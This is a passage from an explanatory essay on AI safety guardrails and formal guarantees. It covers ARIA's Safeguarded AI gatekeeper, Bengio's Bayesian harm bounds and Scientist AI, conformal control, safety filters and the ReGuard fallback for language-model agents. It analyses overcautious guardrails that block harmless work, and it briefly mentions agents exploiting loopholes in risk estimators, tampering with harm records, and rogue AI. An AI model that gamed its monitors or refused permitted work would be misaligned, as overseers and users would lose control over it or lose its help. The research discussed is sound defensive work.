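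The script avoids most of the difficulty over good and bad influence on people's minds, because it leaves the robot few ways to persuade anyone. If the script contains 64 sentences, each choice of sentence conveys at most 6 bits, and 20 choices a day convey at most 120 bits, about as much as 15 typed characters. A commenter on the response to critiques pointed out that an AI could also send information through the timing of its answers, so a careful specification would control the pauses as well.

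This specification is tolerable because people can do the work it excludes. A homeowner with a weak roof can call a builder, and one who wants financial advice can ask someone else. The robots still install panels wherever the rules allow, and one specification can serve thousands of sites. The same exclusions would remove much of the reason for having an assistant that people value for handling whatever comes up.

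### How far ahead a proof must look

Dickson objected that formal guarantees in the physical world would last only for short periods at best. The response to critiques leaves open how long guarantees can last but argues that even short ones would be useful. Operators can deploy a system for a limited period and let it continue only if the verifier approves the next period. Otherwise, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. Shorter periods make each proof easier but require proofs more often.

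Dividing the time into shorter periods does not by itself reduce the total risk. If the world model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 10 steps gives 99% confidence, but 50 such proofs in a row give only about 61%, the same as one proof covering all 500 steps.

Short proofs help because the world can be observed between them. After 10 steps, the verifier can start from the robot's actual position, whereas a single long proof must cover every position the robot might have reached by then. With fewer possibilities to cover, the verifier is less likely to block harmless plans. Operators can also check whether the world model's predictions are still accurate and stop if they are not.

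All this assumes that the system has a safe way to stop and that any harm would appear soon enough for the proof to cover it. A robot on level ground can usually stop, and a car can pull over. But nobody can take back advice once it has been given, and its worst effects may appear months after the conversation ends.

According to the response, the approach best suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The response excludes problems that depend on particular individuals' decisions. Total demand from a million households is fairly predictable, even though any one household's demand is not. The world model does not have to be precise. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature, and it may be all a proof needs.

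Designers can also rule out idleness by specifying separately what the system must achieve and which states it must avoid. The verifier must then show that a plan reaches the goal without entering a forbidden state. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem. A power grid controller, for example, must keep supplying electricity without letting the lines overheat.

One commenter on the response, who had attended the workshop that produced the framework paper, called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations of this kind could rule out anything interesting, and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter replied that the framework paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects should provide tests.

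### ARIA's gatekeeper and its change of plan

The largest plan for such a demonstration came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of an ARIA programme, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would keep an autonomous AI system within agreed limits. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, would do much of the work of building it. Some would help human experts write a world model and specifications of safety and success. Others would search for a proof that the autonomous system meets those specifications, and a formally verified proof checker would check any proof they find. A further training process would turn a frontier model into a controller that is easier to verify.

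The programme thus planned to use general AI while limiting its freedom to act. It aimed for a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand in principle and where unreliability was holding back automation. He also wanted existing methods to compare against, because a safe system matters only if people will accept it in place of less safe ones. The machine-learning part was to produce, at least in simulation, a learned controller that had proven safety bounds and outperformed uncertified controllers.

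Dalrymple also argued that the main players in AI could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees if the process took less than 15 years and the restricted systems yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. His diagram put people's current estimate of that share at 3% and the true figure after a successful programme at 20%. These numbers are unmeasured assumptions in a simplified game-theoretic model. But even at 20%, four-fifths of the value is lost, so on this account narrow systems do not need to match general ones to be worth having.

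In late 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the programme's main machine-learning project and decided to broaden its mathematical toolkit instead. Dalrymple explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities the team would have developed would soon arrive anyway. Before the cancellation, he had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

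In *Safeguarded AI* (thesis version 2.0, May 2026), Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, reported that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tooling. She gave the pace of AI progress as the reason. She added that a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Its applications would begin with cybersecurity, where she saw urgent need and unusually good prospects for extending what formal methods can do. Energy, transport, medical devices and other fields would follow as the tools matured. Dalrymple had given much faster feedback as another reason for starting with information technology.

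None of these stated reasons concerns the strictness of specifications. The pivot is only weak evidence that ARIA found safety in the physical world harder to specify than it had hoped. Software usually has sharper specifications than a clinical trial, but the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks would also explain the choice. As part of the pivot, ARIA cancelled its machine-learning project, and with it the work designed to show that a provably safe controller could outperform an ordinary one. Ammann still wants users to compare the programme's verified systems with existing ones, but the first comparisons will concern security.

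### A verified kernel in a helicopter

Security is also where narrow guarantees have the best record. seL4 is a formally verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. HACMS, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles. According to Ammann, these components withstood sustained attempts to break into the vehicles, which included a helicopter.

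The response to critiques says HACMS established that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs. The attacks alone can't support that claim, because a failed attack shows only that one attack failed, and a proof covers only the kinds of attack in its model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have compromised some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Still, the HACMS components withstood the attacks in working machines, so the guarantees were evidently compatible with useful work.

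A kernel's guarantee is narrow in a different way from a solar-panel robot's. The robot can do only one kind of job. A kernel can run almost any program, but its proof covers only a few properties, such as whether one program can interfere with another's memory. Enforcing these properties blocks little useful work, because a well-designed program rarely needs access that nobody meant it to have. An AI assistant running on such a kernel could remain completely general while being guaranteed not to reach certain files. It could still do anything its permissions allow, including sending a harmful message from an account it is allowed to use.

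Dickson made a similar point about NASA's Perseverance lander. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the spacecraft would land safely on Mars.

The need for expert labour has limited these methods more than any loss of usefulness has. HACMS and seL4 both required a great deal of it, and Ammann notes that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of this labour. A proof checker can verify a proof even if the AI that found it is unreliable, so the AI's errors would mostly waste time rather than weaken the guarantee. But if AI helps write the specification, people still have to check that the specification describes what they want.

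### People already use general assistants

The obvious objection is that people already rely on general assistants, and verifying a firewall or a solar-panel robot doesn't make those assistants safe. The commenter who asked for a demonstration complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that their work is feasible, but cite the dangers of current and near-future AI to show that it is important. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI only where they could verify its solutions. Dalrymple assumed his figures of 5% and 20%, so they aren't evidence of what that fraction would be.

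The response to critiques argues that a collection of narrow systems can have wide reach if people can produce them easily enough, with generality coming from the workflow that creates the systems rather than from any single one. Dalrymple and colleagues add that much of the work is done only once, because a new AI model can be checked against existing specifications. This applies when a new model takes over an old task. A new task needs a new specification and often a new world model, so the workflow's generality depends on how easily people can write specifications, which helps explain ARIA's investment in tools for writing and auditing them.

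Narrow systems can also interfere with one another. Dalrymple's thesis gives the example of an epidemic lockdown changing the demand for electricity. Systems for managing epidemics and running the grid might each satisfy their own specifications, yet one could invalidate the assumptions behind the other's proof. This is partly why Dalrymple wanted different fields to build their models in a compatible language.

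Omohundro went further than the response and claimed that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve any problem people want solved as well as an AI without these restrictions. He may be right about designing a chip or scheduling deliveries, but people often go to an assistant before they know exactly what they want. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter to a relative would have to work out most of the answer before they could state the problem formally.

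A better reply is that narrow guarantees can protect people from unverified general systems. According to this argument, verified software in power grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure would limit the damage that a rogue AI, or a person misusing one, could cause. Nobody would have to be persuaded to give up their assistant. But this approach protects only against attacks that pass through the verified infrastructure. A firewall might keep an AI system out of the water supply, but it can't help a patient with a bleeding ulcer whose assistant recommends aspirin.

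## Setting caution by estimated probability of harm

A *guardrail* is a component that checks the actions an AI system proposes and can block them. Many guardrails apply a fixed rule, such as a minimum distance from people or a list of approved DNA sequences. As the aspirin example suggests, such rules suit a drone better than an assistant that gives advice. Some researchers therefore want the guardrail to estimate the probability of harm in each case, allowing for uncertainty about the facts and about what "harm" means. The operator then sets the level of caution by choosing how much risk to accept.

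### The most cautious plausible theory

The idea comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also co-wrote the framework paper on guaranteed safe AI. Earlier "probabilistic shields" also blocked actions based on their estimated risk, but they required knowing the true model of the environment. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that tests for bad behaviour are useful and that the law should require them, but that they are not enough.

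Bengio and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, it can miss a danger that only the right member sees. If it acts only when even its most pessimistic member puts the probability of harm below some limit, the true probability must be below that limit too. But a single alarmist could then veto anything, so the method gives a veto only to theories that remain plausible given the evidence.

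In the mathematical version, a theory τ assigns probabilities to everything the system may observe and to a harm event H, which either happens or doesn't. Bayes' rule turns the prior plausibility of each theory into a posterior, given the data D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

The simpler of the paper's two main bounds assumes independent observations from an unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction from the theory with the highest product. With enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The true theory eventually becomes more plausible than any other, so another theory can have the highest product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. The bound doesn't specify how much data is enough.

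When an agent learns as it acts, its observations depend on one another, and the true theory may never come to dominate. In this case, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among those it kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever dropping below δ times its prior.

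Both bounds require the true theory to be among the candidates and rely on posteriors that nobody can compute exactly for a rich set of theories. A forum post with the same title, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describes the ambition as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to "a formal proof of safety". Its author also accepts that obtaining the harm estimates would probably require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows.

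### An experiment with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem modelled on a slot machine whose arms pay out at rates the player has to learn. Each episode offers ten arms, and each arm has some of ten possible features. An arm's mean reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and actual rewards vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 1.

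The bandit explodes and ends the episode if any single reward exceeds a limit E. The researchers set E to the average, across episodes, of the best arm's mean reward. The arms that pay best are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The agent starts by treating 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely, updates its beliefs after each pull and favours arms it expects to pay well.

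Each guardrail rejects an arm if its estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold C. With C = 0.1, a guardrail with access to the hidden list would reject any arm whose mean reward was within about 1.28 of E. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and varied C and α.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the hidden list | Almost none at small C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
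| Averages over all theories | None at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the list |
| Highest estimate in the kept set, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Highest estimate in the kept set, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to averaging, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
| Highest estimate in the kept set, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects an arm | Higher, until early explosions at C = 0.1 reduce it |
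| Theory with the highest product | Few | Low |

A threshold of C = 0.1 isn't safe even with perfect knowledge, because it applies to each pull separately. If each pull has a 10% risk of an explosion, the risk over 25 pulls is 93%.

Because each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, 95% confidence in the guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, where the guardrail rejects almost everything. At larger values of α, the estimates were too low less often than the theorem allows. But for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the danger. A middling α thus gave up the 95% guarantee without clearly improving on a plain average.

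This is a small artificial problem, and a better set of theories might work better on other problems. But Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theory may fit all of a system's data, however much it has, and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

### Several readings of "harm"

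The same method can handle uncertainty about what a specification means, because theories can differ in what they count as harm. Suppose a novelist asks an assistant for a frank review of a manuscript, and the guardrail has instructions to prevent "harm". It considers four readings of the word, with these invented figures:

| Reading of "harm" | Weight | Probability that the review causes it | Weight × probability |
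|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Injury or illness | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Injury, illness or financial loss | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| Any of these, or serious distress | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The average probability of harm is about 2.1%, and the worst case is 20%. If the operator sets a limit of 5%, a guardrail that uses the average sends the review, and one that uses the worst case withholds it.

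The operator chooses between these extremes by setting the share α. The broadest reading holds 10% of the total weight, so the guardrail keeps it if α is 0.1 or less. If α is 0.15, the guardrail drops it, the highest remaining harm estimate is 0.002, and the novelist gets the review. But if the broadest reading is right and its prior weight was also 0.1, the theorem offers 95% confidence only when α is below 0.005, and a guardrail that cautious would withhold the review.

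The average works well for a single decision if the weights are reasonable, but it is less informative about a policy. If the assistant sends 1,000 such reviews, it causes about 21 harms on average, but it harms about 200 people if the broadest reading is correct and one or two if any other is. An operator who would tolerate 21 harms might not accept a 10% chance of 200. The worst-case rule avoids that chance, but it withholds all 1,000 reviews because of a reading that is probably wrong.

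Under the worst-case rule, a new reading can raise the estimated probability of harm to 100%, however little weight the reading has. This is one way the paralysis Collman predicted could arise. Under the averaging rule, a new reading with 1% weight can raise the estimate by at most one percentage point.

More data about novelists will improve the 0.2 estimate, but only evidence about people's intentions can show which reading the operator meant. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with records of harm. A theory about harm and a theory about *recorded* harm make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so observations can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, before any data have shown the difference.

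### A limit on the rise in harm

Bengio later made the guardrail part of a larger design called Scientist AI, which he is developing at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Predictor" that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. Most text enters its training data as evidence of what somebody said. For example, a website's claim that the Earth is flat is recorded as the fact that the website made the claim. Training never rewards the Predictor for how its answers affect the world, so the paper calls it disinterested.

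The designers describe a harmful event H in words. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of H if the answer goes out, p₁, and the probability if the system abstains, p₀. The guardrail then calculates the rise in log-odds,

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)),

counts any fall as zero, and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold. If H is ambiguous, the Predictor's estimate takes the different readings into account, so a dangerous reading pushes the guardrail towards withholding.

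Suppose a guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by more than 0.5. It would block an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, a log-odds increase of about 0.69, although this adds only one harm per 1,000 cases. It would allow an answer that raises the probability from 10% to 14%, an increase of about 0.38, which adds 40 harms per 1,000 cases.

This happens because log-odds measure roughly the proportional increase when probabilities are small. A threshold of 0.5 lets each answer multiply the odds of harm by up to about 1.65, which could raise a probability of 0.1% to 0.165%, or one of 10% to 15.5%. This limit makes sense if H is a catastrophe that should almost never happen, since doubling even a tiny risk of catastrophe is serious. For common and minor harms, the limit gives odd results. The novelist's review would pass a 5% limit on the average,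 but if the chance of harm without the review is 0.1%, the review raises the log-odds by about 3.1, six times the threshold.

Comparing each answer with abstaining also has an advantage over a flat limit. Under a 5% limit, a patient who faces a 10% risk of harm whatever the assistant does would get no answers. The Scientist AI guardrail would still give any answer that left the risk at about 10%. But the comparison assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where not answering is dangerous need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs some conservative default action.

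To keep log-odds finite, the paper clips every probability to lie between some small ε and 1 − ε. In the first of these examples, an ε of 0.2% would make the guardrail treat 0.1% and 0.2% as the same number and let the answer through. The choice of ε therefore determines how small a risk the guardrail can detect.

### What the safety theorem assumes and excludes

A guardrail of this kind is only as trustworthy as the Predictor behind it. In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind its own guardrail, over a whole deployment, raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit compared with always abstaining. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

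P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. C_bad limits how much training can multiply that share. If one in a million were dangerous at the start and training could multiply the share by at most 100, the bound would be one in 10,000.

The proof takes only a few lines because the result depends mostly on the assumptions. The theorem requires C_bad to exist, and it is useful only if the product is small. The paper argues that C_bad should be small because training doesn't reward causing H or any other outcome, and that R_shell should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its example, serious harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 important turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors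 are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper calls the 1% illustrative. If the errors had a common cause, the share could be enormously larger.

The wider safety argument needs the further assumption that even an ideal Predictor's guarded answers stay within the limit over a whole deployment. A per-answer threshold can't ensure this by itself. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.5 could together raise its probability from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing an overall risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work. They also assume that nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm.

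The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so if the data contain no sign that a molecule is toxic, the guardrail can release its recipe and still count as safe. The theorem also does not cover manipulative queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, interactions between several Predictors, or people using an honest Predictor for harmful ends.

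These exclusions leave the narrow but important question of whether the guardrail might quietly work against the people relying on it. An operator would still need tests to estimate how often it will be wrong. Neither factor in the bound can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could show that R_shell is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training loss, but failing to find any would not show that R_shell is small.

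LawZero says that its results show "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception very unlikely. This claim concerns the Predictor, but the trade-off between strictness and usefulness remains because someone still has to decide how much risk justifies withholding an answer. In the bandit experiment, even with the guardrail that knew the true probabilities, explosions were frequent at one threshold and rare at another.

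### Adjusting caution after losses

The Bayesian guardrails need a good set of theories before the system acts. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, propose a method that makes no assumptions about how the world works and instead adjusts the level of caution as results come in. A dial λ controls how boldly the system acts. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and moves the dial:

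new λ = λ + η(ε − ℓ).

Here ε is the average loss the operator will accept, and η sets how quickly the dial moves. Suppose ε is 0.05, η is 0.1 and each failure counts as a loss of 1. A failure lowers the dial by 0.095 and a success raises it by 0.005, so 19 successes undo one failure.

The method needs some setting λ_safe that is cautious enough. If the dial stays at or below that setting for K steps, the average loss over those steps must not exceed ε. Lekeufack and colleagues then prove that after t decisions, for any t of at least K, the average loss is at most

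ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t,

where λ₁ is the starting position. If the dial starts 1 above the safe setting and K is 5, the bound is 20% after 100 decisions, 6.5% after 1,000 and 5.15% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses, and however poor the system's predictions are.

In one of the paper's simulations, a factory robot picked items off a conveyor belt and dropped more of them when the belt moved faster. The controller adjusted the speed without knowing how speed affected failures. Across 1,000 runs, it kept average failures within the 5% target and did as well as a comparison controller that had been given the right speed in advance. The method is useful here because failures are frequent enough to learn from and a dropped item does little harm.

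In another simulation, a robot moved through a crowd based on recorded movements of real pedestrians. A planner that always used the most cautious setting never reached its goal, and one that ignored people reached it in under 9 seconds but hit someone. A method that enlarges its predictions after every mistake took 25 to 27 seconds and still had collisions. It often blocked the robot's way because of errors about pedestrians far from the robot. The conformal controller, which responds only to errors that affect its decisions, finished in 16 to 17.5 seconds without a collision at three of four adjustment speeds, and collided at the slowest.

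The target in that test was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person, but even on its collision-free runs the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone. Because the method controls the average distance rather than the closest approach, it is unsuitable for preventing rare catastrophes. As long as nothing goes wrong, the dial keeps rising and the system becomes less cautious, until the first disaster reverses this. The bound is also uninformative for early decisions, since in the example above it exceeds 100% for the first 15.

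Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that sets the level of caution in advance, using recorded or simulated calibration cases. It keeps the expected loss on the next case at or below ε if the cases are exchangeable (their order does not affect their joint probability) and less cautious settings never reduce the loss. By their formula, a limit of one catastrophe in a million would require at least 999,999 calibration cases, even if none of them contained a catastrophe. A simulator might supply that many, but the result would then depend on how accurately it models catastrophes.

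The system must also observe its losses. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which applies the method to several agents, notes that each agent has to observe the true outcome after a delay. A robot finds out within seconds whether a pedestrian went left or right, but an assistant may never find out whether its advice made someone ill. Conformal control therefore suits small, visible errors, such as a failed software test that the assistant can rerun, much better than the harms that sceptics worry about most.

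### Who chooses the threshold

A critic could object that all these methods only move the value judgement, since the operator must now decide how much risk is acceptable and what counts as harm instead of which actions to forbid. Bengio and colleagues largely concede this in the Scientist AI paper, where they describe the harmful event and the overall risk limit as normative choices for people to make. They say that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but that theirs doesn't have to be perfect because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it.

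That last point is weaker when the guardrail supervises a capable agent that may exploit gaps in the definition. The 2024 paper lists the related open problem of ensuring that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Setting a probability limit requires a value judgement, but so does writing a fixed rule, where the judgement is harder to see. A ban on discussing drug doses implies some view of how many useful answers are worth giving up to prevent one poisoning, but readers can't tell from the rule what that number is. A 5% limit on the estimated probability of harm makes the acceptable risk explicit, so people can argue about it. A hospital and a games company can also choose different limits without rewriting the whole specification.

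However, publishing the threshold reveals only part of the judgement. In the novelist's case the limit stayed at 5%, and the outcome depended on whether the guardrail used the average or the worst case. The log-odds threshold of 0.5 was the same for both answers, yet it permitted the one that added far more harm. Examining the judgement therefore also requires knowing how the guardrail combines different readings and what it compares each answer with. The weights on the readings are harder to examine because they come from training and nobody chooses them directly.

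A limit on probability also ignores how bad the harm is and how much good the action does. Designers can account for severity by defining several harmful events, each with its own limit. Benefits are harder to account for, because they count only when they make harm less likely. If H includes dying of an untreated illness, an operation that will probably save the patient lowers the probability of H, so the comparison with abstaining favours operating. But a frank review that makes a novel much better prevents no harm, so its benefit is not counted.

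## Safe fallbacks when an action is blocked

A guardrail that only withholds actions leaves open what happens next. In the earlier 50-step example, where 2% of steps met a false block and every block ended the task, about 36% of tasks finished. Suppose instead that a *fallback* takes over after each block. It might be a different action, a backup controller or a person. If it gets the task moving again nine times in ten, the chance that a step ends the task falls to 0.2%, and

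0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90,

so about 90% of tasks finish. The specification is as strict as before and produces just as many false blocks per step, but each one costs much less.

### Acting while there is still time

A fallback has to start early enough to work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The filter must stop the car from going over and also keep it out of every state from which going over has become unavoidable. The *maximal safe set* contains all the states from which some policy can keep the system out of failure forever.

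Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and has no room to turn. It needs 40 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the edge it is inside the maximal safe set, and at 30 metres it is outside, even though it has not reached the edge yet.

The *safety value function* identifies this set. Let ℓ(s) be the distance between state s and failure, with a negative value once the system has failed. Then

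V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ).

Each policy has a smallest margin from failure over time, and V is the largest of these margins. Here the best policy is to brake at once, so V is 20 at 60 metres and −10 at 30 metres. The maximal safe set contains the states where V is at least 0.

A *least-restrictive filter* lets the main policy act until its next step would leave this set. Suppose the main policy wants to keep driving at full speed and the filter checks every half second:

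1. At 60 metres, the filter predicts that the next half second will take the car to 50 metres, where V is 10. It permits the action.
2. At 50 metres, the next state is 40 metres from the edge, where V is 0. The filter still permits the action.
3. At 40 metres, the next state would be 30 metres from the edge, where V is −10. The filter withholds the action and brakes.
4. The filter keeps checking. If the car comes to a side road and the main policy proposes turning onto it, the main policy gets control back.

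A speed limit of 10 metres per second within 100 metres of any cliff would also keep this car safe, but would slow it for 60 metres where full speed is harmless.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) can earn as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails, if it trains and runs behind a perfect filter of this kind. A perfect filter makes no false blocks and no false permissions, relative to a given definition of failure and a given world model. It still forbids a high-reward strategy that carries a tiny risk of failure.

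The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which is impractical to compute exactly for systems with more than about six continuous state variables. Oh and colleagues therefore used learned approximations to test the idea on a simulated car with more than 40 observed variables. A filter that relied directly on a learned value function reduced failures but did not eliminate them. Another filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and permitted the action only if the car then reached a state already known to be safe. With this filter, the car had no failures in five training runs on each of two tasks and earned at least as much reward as with ordinary training. The known safe state was a standstill, and many systems have no comparable state.

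### Shields and backup controllers

These filters developed from two main earlier methods. One is the *shield*, which Alshiekh and colleagues brought to reinforcement learning. They write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". They treat safety as a game in which the environment makes a move and the system responds. The system wins if it never enters a forbidden state, and the shield keeps it in states from which it can win whatever the environment does. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it.

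Designers compute the shield in advance from a simplified model of the environment. The model can be rough as long as it over-approximates the real environment, though this usually makes the shield block some safe actions. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) handle a case where the designers know only a range for each transition probability. Their shield allows all policies that meet the required probability of safety under the worst values in those ranges, and only those. If the ranges are wide, the shield can reject a policy that is safe under the true probabilities, but collecting more data narrows the ranges.

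The other source of this idea is the backup controller. Engineers choose one manoeuvre, such as braking, and check whether it would still work, instead of computing the whole safe set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calls the states from which the manoeuvre works the *recoverable set*. This set is usually smaller than the maximal safe set, because another manoeuvre might succeed where braking fails.

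Such filters also block some actions that would be safe if completed. Imagine a car approaching an empty railway crossing. Driving straight across is safe, but a car that drives on for half a second and then brakes would stop on the rails. *Model predictive shielding* checks only the plan to brake after half a second, so it stops the car before the crossing. A method called gatekeeper, unrelated to ARIA's, also checks plans that switch to the backup later. Since the car could cross first and brake on the far side, gatekeeper lets it continue. Kim and colleagues show that gatekeeper lets the main policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others.

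According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a safe switch must also start early enough to allow for delays in sensing and switching. If the car on the cliff road takes half a second to react, the filter has to intervene 10 metres sooner. The survey also calls for rules for handing control back without constant switching.

### Steering a language model away from failure

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) applies this approach to generative AI. A language-model agent observes only text, such as a web page or a description of a road, rather than the true state of the world. The paper therefore defines the safe set over the model's *latent state*, its internal encoding of recent observations and actions. A latent state is in the safe set if some policy starting from it can prevent failure in the real world.

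ReGuard is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning in simulators to act as a guardrail. For each possible action, it estimates how small the margin before failure would get if the agent took that action and then behaved as safely as possible. If the margin for the agent's proposed action is negative, ReGuard replaces that action with the one that has the largest margin. The training signal comes from outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, rather than from how dangerous the agent's words look.

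In the main test, the system steered a car past two obstacles at constant speed, so it could not brake. ReGuard first drove by itself and was compared with other fallback policies.

| Who steers | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A guardrail that sees the simulator's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A model trained on another model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
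| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Even the guardrail with exact information failed 13% of the time, so some of the runs that ReGuard lost may have been impossible to save. ReGuard almost never blocked an action from which the best possible driver could have recovered, with a false-block rate of 1%. But it detected only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. It avoided false blocks partly because it overestimated its ability to rescue the car.

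Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter around three other language models. They compared it with Llama Guard, an existing guardrail that flags unsafe outputs but offers no alternative. For this comparison, they retrained Llama Guard to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended when it raised an alarm, but the cars reached the goal no more often than without it. Adding a separately trained fallback helped little, since the alarm often came too late for any steering to prevent a crash. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, which supports training the monitor and the fallback together.

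The other two tests are less convincing. In a simulated shop, a guardrail could remove up to five items to keep a cart under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. The score depended only on whether the total was under budget, so a guardrail that removed the items the customer most wanted could have scored just as well.

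In the third test, the guardrail advised a driver played by another language model and raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave the guardrail the correct steering direction, so it only had to word the advice persuasively. With the second driver, it stressed the danger and used capital letters. The fallback here is an attempt to influence someone's mind, the kind of action Collman doubted anyone could specify.

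Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for ReGuard. It also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which few open-ended tasks have.

For ordinary advice, a fallback can be a better answer. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical filter that amends an assistant's reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. In the aspirin example, the assistant could ask whether the person has an ulcer. This keeps the advice useful, but the filter still has to identify ulcers as a relevant risk.

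### Golden handcuffs

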